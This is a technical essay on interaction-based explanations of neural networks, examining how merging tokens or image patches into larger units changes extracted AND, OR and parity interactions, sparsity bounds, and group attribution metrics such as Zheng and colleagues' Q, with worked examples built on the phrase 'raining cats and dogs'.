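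Merging can also create a new concept by adding together effects that were each too small to count as one. Suppose that "rain" with "dogs" and "-ing" with "dogs" each had an effect of 0.1 instead of 0. At a threshold of 0.15, neither would be a concept, but their sum of 0.2 would make "raining" with "dogs" a concept.

With that threshold, the original example has five salient interactions between tokens and two between words. These counts depend on how the researcher sets the threshold. Under the common rule of 5 per cent of the largest effect, the word-level threshold would be 0.04, and the remaining 0.1 for "raining" and "cats" would count as a third salient interaction between words.

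Accumulation and cancellation both become more likely as blocks grow. A block of b variables has 2ᵇ − 1 non-empty subsets, and the number of fine sets that contribute to a coarse effect is the product of these counts across its blocks. For two phrases of five tokens each, it is 31 × 31 = 961. If each of those sets had an effect of 0.001, all with the same sign, the interaction between the phrases would have a magnitude of 0.961. If the signs were random, the magnitude would typically be about 0.03. For two blocks of 14 image patches each, the number of fine sets is about 268 million.

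To calculate coarse interactions, a researcher must therefore add up all the fine ones before applying a threshold. Dropping every effect below 0.15 first would turn the 0.2 for "raining" and "dogs" into 0.

Random noise in the model's outputs does not build up in the same way, because the errors in the fine effects largely cancel when we add them. The same outputs appear in many of these effects with opposite signs. If the noise is independent across outputs, a coarse pair effect has only four times the noise variance of a single output, even when it combines 961 fine effects. The interaction of all ten tokens in those phrases has 1,024 times the noise variance of a single output.

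Block size also affects comparisons between units. Suppose three tokens each add 0.2 to the output and do not interact. If two of them form one word and the third is a word by itself, the words have effects of 0.4 and 0.2, although the three tokens are interchangeable. He and colleagues make the same point about unions, which need not be interchangeable even if every member of one is interchangeable with every member of the other. A long sentence may therefore rank above a short one only because it contains more words.

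Some relations between variables carry over to the blocks they are merged into. Suppose no variable in one block has any effect unless every variable in another block is present, and vice versa. He et al. use the merging formula to show that the two blocks then have an effect only together. The converse does not hold, because two phrases may matter only as a pair due to a single word in each.

### When cancellation helps

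Cancellation can remove a disagreement caused by the masking method. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of filling in missing inputs. One draws their values from the data regardless of the remaining inputs, while the other draws only values that are likely given those inputs.

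Suppose two columns of a table always contain the same number, the model uses only the first column, and knowing the number raises the expected output by 1. With the first filling method, the first column has the whole effect. With the second, either column is enough to determine the number, so each has an effect of 1 and the pair has an effect of −1. Merging the columns gives a single effect of 1 with either method.

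Miroshnikov and colleagues show that the two methods give the same quotient game whenever the groups are statistically independent, so they group inputs by how strongly the inputs depend on one another. This is a good reason to merge columns that carry the same information, since their separate effects would partly reflect the filling method. The case for merging words or image patches is weaker, because the resulting groups, such as neighbouring sentences or regions of a photograph, are rarely independent.

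### Order, number and total strength

A set of k variables can belong to at most k blocks, so merging never raises an interaction's order. If every interaction among the original variables involves at most three variables, every interaction among the merged blocks involves at most three blocks.

Merging also cannot increase the number of non-zero effects, because each fine interaction contributes to exactly one coarse effect, and a coarse effect can be non-zero only if at least one of its contributions is. In the example, the number falls from five to three. Merging can, however, increase the number of salient effects, as it did when it combined the two effects of 0.1, both below the threshold, into one above it.

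The sum of the absolute sizes cannot rise either, because effects of opposite sign partly or fully cancel when they are added. In the example, it falls from 3.5 to 1.7. Complex interactions can still make up a larger share of this sum. The four-token interaction accounts for 0.8 of 3.5, or 23 per cent, before merging. After merging, it is a three-word interaction and accounts for 0.8 of 1.7, or 47 per cent, because most of the pair effects have cancelled.

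This matters for studies such as the one by Cheng and colleagues, who measured how interaction strength is distributed across orders. After merging, a network could appear to rely more on complex interactions even though every interaction has kept its order or moved to a lower one. Such results are comparable only between analyses that use similar units.

### Why the coarse interactions do not determine the fine ones

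The token-level interactions cannot be calculated from the word-level ones, because the word-level outputs are only some of the token-level outputs. Word-level masks never separate "rain" from "-ing", so they leave out eight of the sixteen token-level outputs. Those eight could take any values without changing the word-level results, and each choice of values gives a different list of token-level interactions.

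One possible list assigns each coarse effect to the set of all tokens in its blocks. This gives 0.8 to the pair "rain" and "-ing", 0.1 to the set of "rain", "-ing" and "cats", and 0.8 to the set of all four tokens. These effects match all eight word-level outputs, but they predict an output of 0 for "rain" and "cats" without "-ing", while the model outputs 1.2.

The theory of evidence, which assigns weights to sets of possibilities, has the same problem. *Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) describes how to project weights from a fine division of the possibilities onto a coarser one. It also defines a default for going from coarse to fine, the vacuous extension, which corresponds to the "largest set" rule above, but many other fine assignments have the same projection. Merging variables may preserve even less of the fine structure, because interactions can be negative and cancel when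 added, while the weights in the theory of evidence are never negative.

A non-zero coarse effect means that at least one fine set touching exactly those blocks has a non-zero effect. When the coarse effect is zero, the effects of those fine sets may all be zero or may cancel out.

No later calculation on the coarse outputs can fill this gap. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that the rule for dividing a game's dividends among the players cannot correct a poorly chosen game. Merging variables changes the game, so importance scores computed from the merged variables cannot correct a poor choice of which variables to merge.

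Splitting a variable therefore requires new model runs, though sometimes only a few. To check whether the 0.1 for "raining" and "cats" hides stronger effects, we need the outputs on all eight subsets of "rain", "-ing" and "cats". The word-level analysis already includes four of them. The other four are "rain" alone, "-ing" alone, and each of them with "cats", and running the model on these reveals the 1.0 and the −0.9. In general, checking a set of blocks that contains k variables takes at most 2ᵏ runs, which is feasible for a few short words but not for two long sentences.

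### Partitions that cut across each other

Sometimes neither of two partitions is finer than the other. Suppose one annotator divides the example into "raining" and "cats dogs", and another divides it into "raining cats" and "dogs", with "and" still in the fixed background. Their common refinement is the coarsest partition that keeps every boundary from both. Here it consists of the three individual words, so we can calculate the interactions for both partitions from the word-level interactions.

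| Annotator's blocks | Effect of each block alone | Effect of the pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "raining" and "cats dogs" | 0.8 and 0 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 |
| "raining cats" and "dogs" | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and 0 | 0.8 |

Both lists contain a 0.9 and a 0.8, but the numbers mean different things. The first annotator's 0.9 includes the interaction of all the words, while the second annotator's 0.9 does not involve "dogs". Matching effects by size would pair the wrong ones.

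The two annotators' analyses share only two masks, the full phrase and the fully masked one, so neither list determines the other. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) calls two divisions of a set of possibilities compatible if some finer division can express both. Partitions of the same tokens always meet the analogous condition, because the division into individual tokens can express both.

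The comparison can take many more model runs than the original analyses. Cutting a text into ten consecutive phrases creates nine internal boundaries. If two such partitions share no boundaries, their common refinement has 19 pieces and needs 524,288 masked versions, instead of 1,024 for each original partition. If the blocks are not consecutive, as with objects in a photograph, the common refinement of two ten-block partitions can have up to 100 blocks, which is far too many to test exhaustively.

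### OR interactions and refitting

The merging formula also holds for OR interactions. When a mask keeps the variables in T, an OR effect contributes to the output if its set overlaps T. If T consists of whole blocks, a set overlaps T exactly when T contains at least one of the blocks the set touches. We can therefore group the OR effects by the blocks they touch, as we did with the AND effects. Li and Zhang prove that only one list of OR effects can match a given set of outputs, so the coarse OR effect of Q is the sum of the OR effects of all fine sets that touch exactly the blocks in Q.

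In the review that calls a film "boring and disappointing", merging the two adjectives turns their OR interaction of −1 into a single-variable effect of −1. The list of interactions then no longer shows that either word alone would have produced the effect.

When an analysis uses both AND and OR interactions, a researcher who merges variables can either keep the token-level split between them and add up the AND and OR effects separately, or fit a new split by minimising the total size of the coarse effects. Both methods match the model's output on every coarse mask, but they can give different concepts.

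A review from Kang and colleagues' paper on the Sparse Möbius Transform suggests how this can happen. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" were strongly negative separately and strongly positive together for a BERT classifier. To simplify with invented numbers, suppose that keeping only one of the two words lowers the score by 0.6 compared with masking both, and that keeping both leaves it unchanged.

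With only AND interactions, the effects are −0.6 for "never", −0.6 for "fails" and 1.2 for the pair, a total size of 2.4. The mixture of AND and OR interactions with the smallest total size, 1.2, has an AND effect of 0.6 and an OR effect of −0.6 for the pair. If we merge the words and keep this split, "never fails" has both effects, and both are salient. But AND and OR mean the same thing for a single variable, so the two effects always appear together and cancel. A new fit gives the phrase no effect.

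Refitting can never increase the total size of the effects, because the old split is still one of the options. Sometimes it cannot reduce the total either. Every effect is active on the original input, so the non-constant effects add up to v(N) − v(∅), and their total size cannot be smaller than that difference. In the running example, the word-level effects are all positive and add up to 1.7. No refit can shorten the list of effects, although it could label the single-variable effect of "raining" as AND or OR.

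The tolerance for noise is another source of differences. Li and Zhang tie it to the gap between v(N) and v(∅), which is the same for every partition, but the optimiser may use the tolerance differently when it has fewer outputs to match. The published penalties also differ, since Cheng and colleagues include the constant term and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* leaves it out.

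Because of these differences, comparing a fitted token-level list with a separately fitted word-level list mixes the effect of merging with the effect of refitting. Merging the variables with the old split kept shows the effect of merging alone, and refitting on the merged variables then shows how much the optimiser changes the interactions.

### Parity effects

The parity coefficients that SPEX searches for follow a different rule, because the sign attached to F(T) depends only on whether a mask keeps an even or an odd number of the variables in T. A coarse mask keeps or removes all the variables in a block together, so a block can change the sign only if it contains an odd number of variables from T. The coarse coefficient of Q is therefore the sum of F(T) over all sets T that have an odd number of members in each block of Q and an even number in every other block, a property that Kang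 and colleagues call aliasing.

Merging two variables therefore adds their parity effect to the constant. In the running example, "rain" and "-ing" have a parity coefficient of 0.20, so merging them raises the constant from 0.325 to 0.525, and no coefficient for "raining" includes the 0.20. Their AND interaction, by contrast, remains visible as part of the effect of "raining".

In the simplified "never fails" example, the constant is −0.3 and the two words have a parity coefficient of 0.3. Merging the words into one variable adds these two numbers, so the constant becomes zero and no other terms remain.

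Merging "rain" and "-ing" into "raining" turns an AND interaction of "rain", "-ing" and "cats" into an interaction of "raining" and "cats", but a parity coefficient of the same three tokens loses both merged tokens and is added to the coefficient for "cats" alone. A researcher who has token-level results from SPEX and wants word-level AND interactions can either convert the coefficients to AND interactions and then merge, or merge the coefficients by the odd-and-even rule and then convert. Both give the same answer, but applying the AND merging rule directly to parity coefficients gives a wrong one.

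A result about functions with on/off inputs and outputs suggests that parity is unusual. *On the arity gap of polynomial functions* (2011) studies how many variables stop mattering when two of them are merged by forcing them to be equal. At least one is always lost, because two variables become one. With four or more variables, only parity functions and their negations lose two or more whichever pair is merged. Every other such function has at least one pair that can be merged while the new variable and all the remaining ones still affect the output. That pair depends on the function, so the result does not guarantee that merging the tokens of a particular word is safe.

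## Which mathematical guarantees depend on the choice of units

Universal matching and the merging formula hold for every model and every partition. But a guarantee that the list of concepts will be short depends on how the model responds when a researcher masks the chosen units, so it can hold for tokens and fail for words, or the other way round.

### Why a perfect match is no evidence for the units

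Suppose we merge the tokens of "raining cats and dogs" badly, putting "rain" and "dogs" in one block and "-ing" and "cats" in another. The model outputs 0.2 for the first block alone, −0.9 for the second alone, and 1.7 for the whole phrase. The AND effects are therefore 0.2 for the first block, −0.9 for the second, and 2.4 for the two together. These effects match the model's output exactly on all four masks, so the badly chosen blocks fit as well as tokens or words do.

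In their fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues compared the extracted interactions with the outputs of several language models on every masked version of the input and found errors close to zero. This confirms that the extraction worked, but not that words were the right units.

A close fit from only the strongest interactions is better evidence because the identity does not guarantee it, but coarse units make it easier to achieve. Six variables have only 64 AND interactions, so a list of the 100 strongest could include them all and fit perfectly.

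### The 2024 conditions for a short list

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, derived a limit on the number of salient AND interactions. Let ū(k) be the average of v(S) − v(∅) over all sets S of k variables. Their proof assumes three things about the model and the input:

- Order cap: no interaction has more than a certain number of variables, and this number is smaller than n.
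- Monotonicity: ū(k) never falls as k increases.
- Polynomial lower bound: for some constant p > 0, ū(j) ≥ (j/k)^p · ū(k) whenever j ≤ k.

Keeping half the variables preserves, on average, at least half of the output's rise above v(∅) when p = 1 and at least a quarter when p = 2. A small p therefore means that the model is robust to missing variables.

In the running example, the averages with zero to four tokens unmasked are 0, 0.05, 0.22, 0.5 and 1.7. They rise, but p must be at least 4.25 because masking one token cuts the average from 1.7 to 0.5. With the three words as variables, the averages are 0, 0.27, 0.57 and 1.7, and p = 2.71 is enough. The model and phrase are the same, so the difference in p comes entirely from the units. The order cap fails for both choices of units because the interaction of all the variables is 0.8 in each case.

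The proof links these averages to the interactions. Let A(k) be the sum of all effects of order k. An interaction of order k is active in a fraction C(m,k)/C(n,k) of the masks that keep m variables, so

ū(m) = Σ_k [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] · A(k).

Limits on the averages therefore limit each A(k), which can grow roughly as n to the power p, with a correction to the exponent.

A sum can be small even when many of the effects in it are large, because effects of opposite sign cancel. To go from the sum to a count, Ren and colleagues use the share of the total strength that remains after cancellation, η(k) = |A(k)| / Σ|I(S)|, where Σ runs over all sets S of order k. The total strength is then |A(k)|/η(k). Each salient interaction has a strength of at least the threshold τ, so at most |A(k)|/(τ·η(k)) interactions of order k can be salient.

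### How often language models meet the conditions

Ren and colleagues tested three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They used ten meaningful words per sentence as variables and left the other words visible. The average output rose throughout in 85 to 90 per cent of the sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. Out of 1,024 possible sets, the models had an average of 29 to 51 salient interactions per sentence, below the bound of 184 to 293.

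The sentences that failed monotonicity had more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but still few. The conditions are therefore sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. The pass rate also depends on which sentences the researchers kept. They discarded those in which restoring all ten words raised the log odds by less than a threshold of 1 to 3, depending on the model. Sentences with little or no overall rise are the most likely to fail monotonicity. When comparing results with the bound, the researchers capped interactions at nine variables, which excludes only the interaction of all ten.

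Later papers mostly count the strong interactions directly. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* reports that each input typically has no more than about 50, and the fine-tuning study by Zhang and colleagues gives a usual range of 50 to 150. These counts are good evidence that interactions are sparse for the units analysed, whether or not the conditions hold.

### The 2026 criteria and their bound

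In their work on the emergence of symbolic patterns, Zhang and colleagues use two criteria and drop the order cap. They write v̄(k) for the average output with k variables kept, scaled so that v(∅) = 0 and v(N) is below 1. Monotonicity now requires v̄(k) to rise with every additional variable. Smoothness requires

|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. In other words, the average gain from one more variable can differ from the next gain by at most C/n.

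Their bound on the number of salient interactions, which covers both AND and OR effects, is

U = M/(η·ε).

Here ε is both the salience threshold and the permitted matching error. To compute the total for a set of effects, one adds the effects of each order, separately for AND and OR, and then adds the absolute values of these sums. M is the smallest total among sets of effects that reproduce the average outputs to within ε. The cancellation coefficient η is the total for the extracted interactions divided by the sum of their individual absolute effects. It ranges from 0, when the effects within every order cancel completely, to 1, when none cancel. The step from strength to count is the same as in the 2024 proof, so the formula strictly bounds only an explanation whose total equals M.

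Zhang and colleagues found a mean η of 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks. η exceeded 0.1 for more than 96.6 per cent of the inputs to language models and 86.9 per cent of the images. Cancellation multiplies the bound by about 2.7 at the language-model mean, about 4.0 at the image-network mean, and ten at η = 0.1.

The effects must add up to nearly the full output, so if v(N) is close to 1, M cannot be much below 1. Zhang and colleagues set ε at 2 per cent of the average gap between the original and fully masked outputs. For an input with a typical gap and a mean η, the bound U is therefore at least about 130 for a language model and 200 for an image network. Bounds of this size are a real restriction for ten variables, which have 2,048 possible interactions. But if coarser units leave only six variables, there are just 128 possible interactions, so with the same η the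 bound would exclude none of them, even when the model meets both criteria.

The bound also has limited use as a prediction. Zhang and colleagues estimate M by drawing 10,000 sequences of averages that meet the criteria and taking the 95th percentile, so some sequences exceed their figure. They do not derive η from theory, and calculating it requires the interactions themselves, which a researcher could use to count the salient ones directly. Ren and colleagues' bound depends on the same kind of information about cancellation, although they write that their conditions guarantee sparsity without anyone having to compute the interactions.

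Merging variables can raise or lower η. In the running example, η rises from 0.49 for tokens to 1 for words because the positive and negative pair effects cancel within the word-level effects. To see how η can fall, suppose two variables have an interaction of +1 and a third has an effect of −1 by itself. These effects have different orders, so η is 1. Merging the pair turns its interaction into a single-variable effect. The two order-1 effects then sum to zero, so η drops to 0 and the bound becomes infinite, although the model still has only two interactions.

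### Which conditions survive merging

The order cap still holds when we merge input variables, because merging never raises an interaction's order, but it may no longer be useful. If we merge ten words into three phrases, a cap of three excludes no interactions, and the 2024 proof no longer applies unless the interactions also satisfy a lower cap.

Monotonicity can fail. Take four variables with the following invented outputs, and merge them into the blocks {1,2} and {3,4}.

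| Variables kept | v |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0 |
| any one | 0.1 |
| {1,2} or {3,4} | −1 |
| any other pair | 1 |
| any three | 0.5 |
| all four | 1 |

Before merging, the averages rise at every step, from 0 to 0.1, 0.33, 0.5 and 1. After merging, they are 0, −1 and 1. Four of the six pairs in the unmerged average cross the blocks, and their high outputs outweigh the low outputs of the other two. The merged analysis leaves out those four pairs.

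The other conditions on the averages fail too. After merging, no value of p satisfies the polynomial lower bound, because the average for one block is negative while the full output is positive. The smallest C that satisfies the smoothness condition rises from 1.33 to 6.

Other ways of pairing the same variables cause no such drop. With the blocks {1,3} and {2,4}, or {1,4} and {2,3}, the averages are 0, 1 and 1. Across all three pairings, the mean output for one block is 0.33, the same as the average for two separate variables. For any model, if we choose equal-sized blocks at random, the expected averages lie on the original curve. But researchers choose blocks deliberately, joining the tokens of a word or the patches of an object, and these are the variables most likely to have unusual outputs together.

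Zhang and colleagues expect their criteria to hold widely because averaging over many masks smooths out anomalies. Merging variables weakens this argument because it leaves fewer masks to average over. With ten variables, 252 masks keep exactly five of them, but if we merge the variables into five pairs, at most ten masks keep any given number of pairs.

A stronger form of monotonicity carries over to any partition. If restoring a variable never lowers the output, whatever else is visible, then restoring a whole block never lowers it either, so the averages cannot fall. Ren and colleagues do not assume this property, since some variables are irrelevant or count against the correct class. The running example violates it, because restoring "-ing" when only "cats" is visible lowers the output from 0 to −0.9.

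### Sparse lists from poorly chosen units

Ren and colleagues describe their proof as "agnostic to the selection of input variables". This is true in that the theorem applies to any variables that meet its conditions, but those conditions may hold for one choice of variables and not for another.

Whether a model has sparse interactions can depend on the units. In one of their own examples of a model without sparse interactions, the output is +1 when an odd number of variables remains and −1 when an even number does. With ten variables, all 1,023 non-empty sets have non-zero AND effects. If we merge the variables into five pairs, every mask keeps an even number of variables, so the output is always −1 and no interactions are left. The pair-level explanation is as short as possible and matches the output on every pair-level mask, but it doesn't show that the output depends on whether the number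 of remaining variables is odd or even.

For a network trained on the similar task of judging whether ten binary digits contained an odd number of ones, the measured values of p were between 9.9 and 19.7.

Merging can also shorten a list usefully. Ren and colleagues mention a network that recognises the sky if at least one of many patches is blue. Describing this rule only with AND interactions requires a separate effect for every combination of the patches. Merging the patches into one region leaves a single effect, and for many purposes "sky" is the concept we want. We cannot tell this useful simplification from the loss of the odd-or-even rule by the length of the list alone.

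They also enlarged the marked image regions from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 in a network that recognises the handwritten digit three, and the interactions remained sparse. This supports sparsity over a moderate range of region sizes in one simple task, but the test did not cover units such as whole objects or sentences.

They also argue that sparsity and universal matching imply that the same interactions recur across inputs, because otherwise the network would have to encode an enormous number of patterns. This makes recurrence plausible but does not prove it, because neither property limits how many patterns a network can learn across a whole dataset.

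### Checking the criteria on merged image blocks

For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues extracted interactions from ten single blocks, but to save computation they checked their criteria on the thirteen merged variables (twelve pairs of blocks and one single block).

They report that the two criteria hold for most inputs across their models. For images, such a result supports the bound for an analysis of the thirteen merged variables, but it does not establish that the criteria hold for the ten single blocks. The two analyses share at most 32 masked versions of any image, because only masks that hide whole pairs, or the one unpaired block, can belong to both.

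We also cannot infer how single blocks behave from how pairs behave. Suppose two pairs give 0.5 each and 1 together, so that the averages rise from 0 to 0.5 to 1. Any of the four blocks could still give −1 by itself, and masking whole pairs would not reveal this. The sparsity that Zhang and colleagues measured on the ten blocks still holds because they counted those interactions directly, but it remains untested whether the two criteria explain that sparsity.

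Testing this would take no extra model runs, because the extraction already produced the outputs on all 1,024 masks of the ten blocks. Averaging those outputs separately for each number of blocks kept gives the required curve. For language models and 3D point clouds, Zhang and colleagues did use the same variables for both steps.

All 25 single blocks can also be checked if estimates are good enough. Ren and colleagues suggest running only a sample of the masks for each number of kept variables. With up to 300 masks per number, this takes fewer than 7,000 runs per image, which is less than the exact check on thirteen variables. Smoothness would need more samples than monotonicity because it combines three estimated averages. If their errors are equal and independent, the result has about 2.4 times the error of one average.

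## Testing whether a model treats a group of variables as one unit

A relatively direct way to test whether "rain" and "-ing" belong together is to compare the interactions that contain the whole group with those that contain only part of it. A perfect fit or a short list of concepts doesn't show this. Zheng and colleagues developed such a test while studying why a group's importance score can differ from the combined scores of its members.

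### Two scores for the same word

In the "raining cats and dogs" example, sharing each interaction equally gives Shapley values of 1.2 for "rain", 0.05 for "-ing", 0.25 for "cats" and 0.2 for "dogs", so the two tokens of "raining" total 1.25. If we merge those tokens before calculating Shapley values for the three words, "raining" receives its own effect of 0.8, half of the 0.1 it shares with "cats" and a third of the 0.8 it shares with both other words, for a total of about 1.12. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of disagreement a conflict of attributions.

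In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove that the two scores agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They prefer the merged score, partly because it takes far less computation. With 50 variables in five groups, it reduces the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than 10¹³. They also write that there is no gold standard for grouping variables, and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings.

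*Why Groups Matter* by Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) gives another reason to prefer the merged score, using a credit-scoring example. A lender can record late payments as separate counts of short delays (under three months) and long delays, or as a total and a count of long delays. Both records contain the same information. In the example, a client has 40 long delays, no short ones and a third input of 20, and any one non-zero input is enough to bring the model's predicted risk close to 1. With the first record, two inputs are non-zero and share the attribution equally, so late payments receive 1/2. With the second, the total and the long delays are both 40, so three inputs share it and late payments receive 2/3. The merged score is 1/2 with either record.

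The score of a merged group cannot show whether the group should have been merged. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) points out that this score depends only on coalitions that contain all of the group or none of it. For example, the score for "raining" never uses the model's output on "rain" without "-ing".

### The group attribution φ(S)

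Zheng and colleagues define a third score, which does use those outputs:

φ(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} (|S|/|T|) · I(T).

The sum includes only interactions that contain every variable in S. Each interaction's effect is split equally among its variables, and the group receives the shares of its members. If an explanation has both AND and OR interactions, I(T) is the sum of T's AND and OR effects. For a group of one variable, φ(S) is the ordinary Shapley value, written φ(i) below.

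Let A = {1,2} be the group for "raining". Two interactions contain both tokens. The pair itself has a value of 0.6, and the set of all four tokens has a value of 0.8. The group receives all of the first value and half of the second, so φ(A) = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0.

This is 0.25 less than the tokens' combined Shapley values. To see where the difference comes from, add up the Shapley values of the group's members. An interaction T gives 1/|T| of its effect to each member it contains, or |T∩S|/|T| in total. The interactions that contain all of S add up to φ(S), so the rest must come from interactions that split the group, meaning that they contain some of its variables but not all:

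Σ_{i ∈ S} φ(i) − φ(S) = Σ_{T splits S} (|T∩S|/|T|) · I(T).

In the example, "rain" alone contributes 0.2, "rain" with "cats" contributes 0.5, and "-ing" with "cats" contributes −0.45, which add up to 0.25.

Zheng and colleagues argue that forcing a group's score to equal the sum of its members' scores is unconvincing when the model has interactions that split the group. They consider a score more faithful if it accounts for the difference. The output still divides completely. In the example, the 1.7 consists of 1.0 for the group, 0.45 for "cats" and "dogs", and 0.25 from interactions that split the group. They also see φ(S) as a useful summary because it combines the effects of all sets that contain a given group, whereas a list of interactions keeps the effects of overlapping sets apart.

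They prove that φ(S) satisfies versions of the usual axioms for importance scores, including symmetry and additivity. These axioms do not determine the score uniquely, because replacing |S|/|T| with 1/|T| would also satisfy them. By contrast, *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* reports that the merged score is the only extension of the Shapley value that satisfies that paper's five axioms.

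### Which conflict the theorem explains

Zheng and colleagues introduce the conflict as a disagreement between two partitions, which in the example is the gap between 1.25 and 1.12. Their theorem explains a different gap, between 1.25 and φ(A) = 1.0, which has a different cause.

If an interaction contains at least one member of the group and m variables outside it, the merged group receives 1/(m + 1) of its effect. When the interaction contains only one member, that member received the same share before merging. For a group of two, the disagreement between the partitions therefore comes entirely from interactions that contain both members and at least one other variable. In the example, the two tokens together receive 2/4 of the four-token interaction's effect of 0.8, while the merged word receives 1/3. The difference is 0.8/6, or about 0.13, which accounts for the whole gap.

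The Banzhaf value, another importance score, eliminates the conflict for pairs but not for larger groups. Zheng and colleagues also write that it cannot eliminate the conflict, which is wrong for pairs. The Banzhaf value gives each member of an interaction T a share of 1/2^(|T|−1). Merging two members doubles the share because T then has one fewer variable, so the merged variable receives exactly what the two had together. For "raining", both calculations give 1.05.

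The theorem still helps in choosing units, because interactions that split a group are the ones that merging can combine or cancel. But neither gap between the scores measures how much merging would lose, for example when the two tokens' interactions with "cats" nearly cancel.

### The metrics R, R′ and Q

*Shapley Sets* (2023) describes a stricter way to form groups, which gives a joint score to variables whose effects cannot be separated in the function. In the running example, all four tokens interact jointly, so they would form a single group. Taken strictly, the method would group them even if the effect of that interaction were tiny. The metrics that Zheng and colleagues propose instead measure the extent to which a model treats a group as a unit.

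R(i) compares two parts of a member's Shapley value. One is its equal share of the group's attribution, φ(S)/|S|, and the other is everything it receives from interactions that split the group:

R(i) = |φ(S)/|S|| / ( |φ(S)/|S|| + |φ(i) − φ(S)/|S|| ).

"Rain" has a share of 0.5 and receives 0.7 from elsewhere, so R = 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. "-ing" has the same share and receives −0.45 from elsewhere, so R = 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53.

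Effects of opposite sign can cancel within either part. R′(i) avoids this by adding absolute values. It is the fraction of a member's total interaction strength that comes from interactions containing the whole group:

R′(i) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} |I(T)|/|T| ÷ Σ_{T ∋ i} |I(T)|/|T|.

In the example nothing cancels within either part, so R′ equals R for both tokens.

Q(S) applies the same idea to the group as a whole:

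Q(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} (|S|/|T|)·|I(T)| ÷ Σ_{T∩S ≠ ∅} (|T∩S|/|T|)·|I(T)|.

The numerator for "raining" is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The denominator adds the strengths of the interactions that split the word, 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.45, giving 2.15. Q(A) is 1.0/2.15, or about 0.47. If an explanation has both AND and OR interactions, R′ and Q add the absolute effects of each kind separately.

A Q value above 0.5 means that more of the members' strength comes from interactions that include the whole group than from interactions that split it. If Q is 1, merging the group loses nothing, because every interaction that involves any member involves all of them.

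The formulas also imply that Q(S) is the harmonic mean of the members' R′ values, so it must lie between the smallest and largest of them. Readers can use this to check published scores.

### Functions with known interactions

Zheng and colleagues first tested the metrics on 20 functions, each a weighted sum of products of on/off variables. The products are the true interactions. They trained a small network to imitate each function and scored three types of group:

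- Faithful groups lie wholly inside a true interaction, and no true interaction splits them.
- Partly faithful groups lie inside one true interaction, but another splits them.
- Unfaithful groups are split by true interactions and never appear whole.

| Group | Average R | Average R′ | Average Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Partly faithful | 0.471 | 0.608 | 0.590 |
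| Unfaithful | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

The three types differ clearly, but the definition of Q nearly guarantees this. Computed on the functions themselves, Q is exactly 1 for every faithful group and 0 for every unfaithful one. The experiment shows that the networks learned the functions closely and that the extraction recovered what they had learned. It cannot show that a group with a high Q is a good unit for an explanation, because the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" depend on the same property that Q measures.

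(The labels also vary slightly. In the conference slides by Zheng and colleagues, a faithful group must lie inside exactly one true interaction and share no variable with any other, while the paper also allows several interactions that contain the whole group.)

### Phrases and image regions

For language, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large and LLaMA to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and hand-picked ten words from each sentence as input variables. They tested "mesmerizing performances" as a group in a sentence that praises "the mesmerizing performances of the leads". They also tested "rivaling blair", which splits a film title, in a sentence that describes a film as "easily rivaling blair witch".

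With BERT-large, Q was 0.743 for "mesmerizing performances" and 0.425 for "rivaling blair". With LLaMA, Q was 0.746 for "mesmerizing performances". R was even lower, at 0.145 for "rivaling" and 0.250 for "blair", while R′ was 0.391 and 0.466. R falls below R′ like this when the effects that contain both words partly cancel.

Some of the published scores do not fit the formulas. For BERT-large, the two words of "mesmerizing performances" have R′ values of 0.682 and 0.685, so Q should be about 0.68, not the published 0.743. For LLaMA, it should be about 0.69. The published 0.425 for "rivaling blair" fits the formulas. The corrected scores rank the two phrases in the same order, but the gap between them is smaller than the published scores suggest.

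Two hand-chosen phrases from different sentences are also weak evidence that Q distinguishes good units from bad ones, because the difference in Q might partly reflect the different interactions in the two sentences. A stronger test would score "blair witch" and "rivaling blair" in the same sentence, then repeat the comparison over hundreds of sentences, taking phrase boundaries from an existing grammatical annotation.

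The image experiments used two networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each image was divided into 8 × 8 regions, and ten were chosen by hand, including neighbouring regions that showed something recognisable and others picked at random. In one photograph, three regions covering a horse's head scored high on all three metrics. Randomly chosen sets of regions scored low.

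These results agree with human judgement, but the regions of the horse's head are also next to each other, while randomly chosen regions are often far apart. An image network may have stronger interactions between neighbouring regions whatever they show. Comparing the head with three adjacent regions that cover part of the neck and part of the sky could show whether adjacency alone explains the results.

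### Group attributions in Go

The Go studies use φ(S) to summarise what KataGo has learned about groups of stones. An explanation of one board typically contains 100 to 250 salient interactions, which Zhou and colleagues consider too many to teach, so they looked for sets of stones that appeared together in several interactions. With guidance from professional players, they marked 50 groups and calculated φ for each, using the ten analysed stones on each board. A positive value favours White.

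Some results matched the players' judgement. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a group lowered φ, and the players agreed that the stone contributed little there. But a lower φ does not show that a stone is weak. φ for the larger group includes only interactions that also contain the new stone, so it can fall because other interactions are left out. Adding a stone with no effect would reduce φ to zero, and so would adding a valuable stone that does not interact with the group. In the running example, adding "cats" to "raining" lowers φ from 1.0 to 0.6, although it raises the model's output from 0.8 to 0.9.

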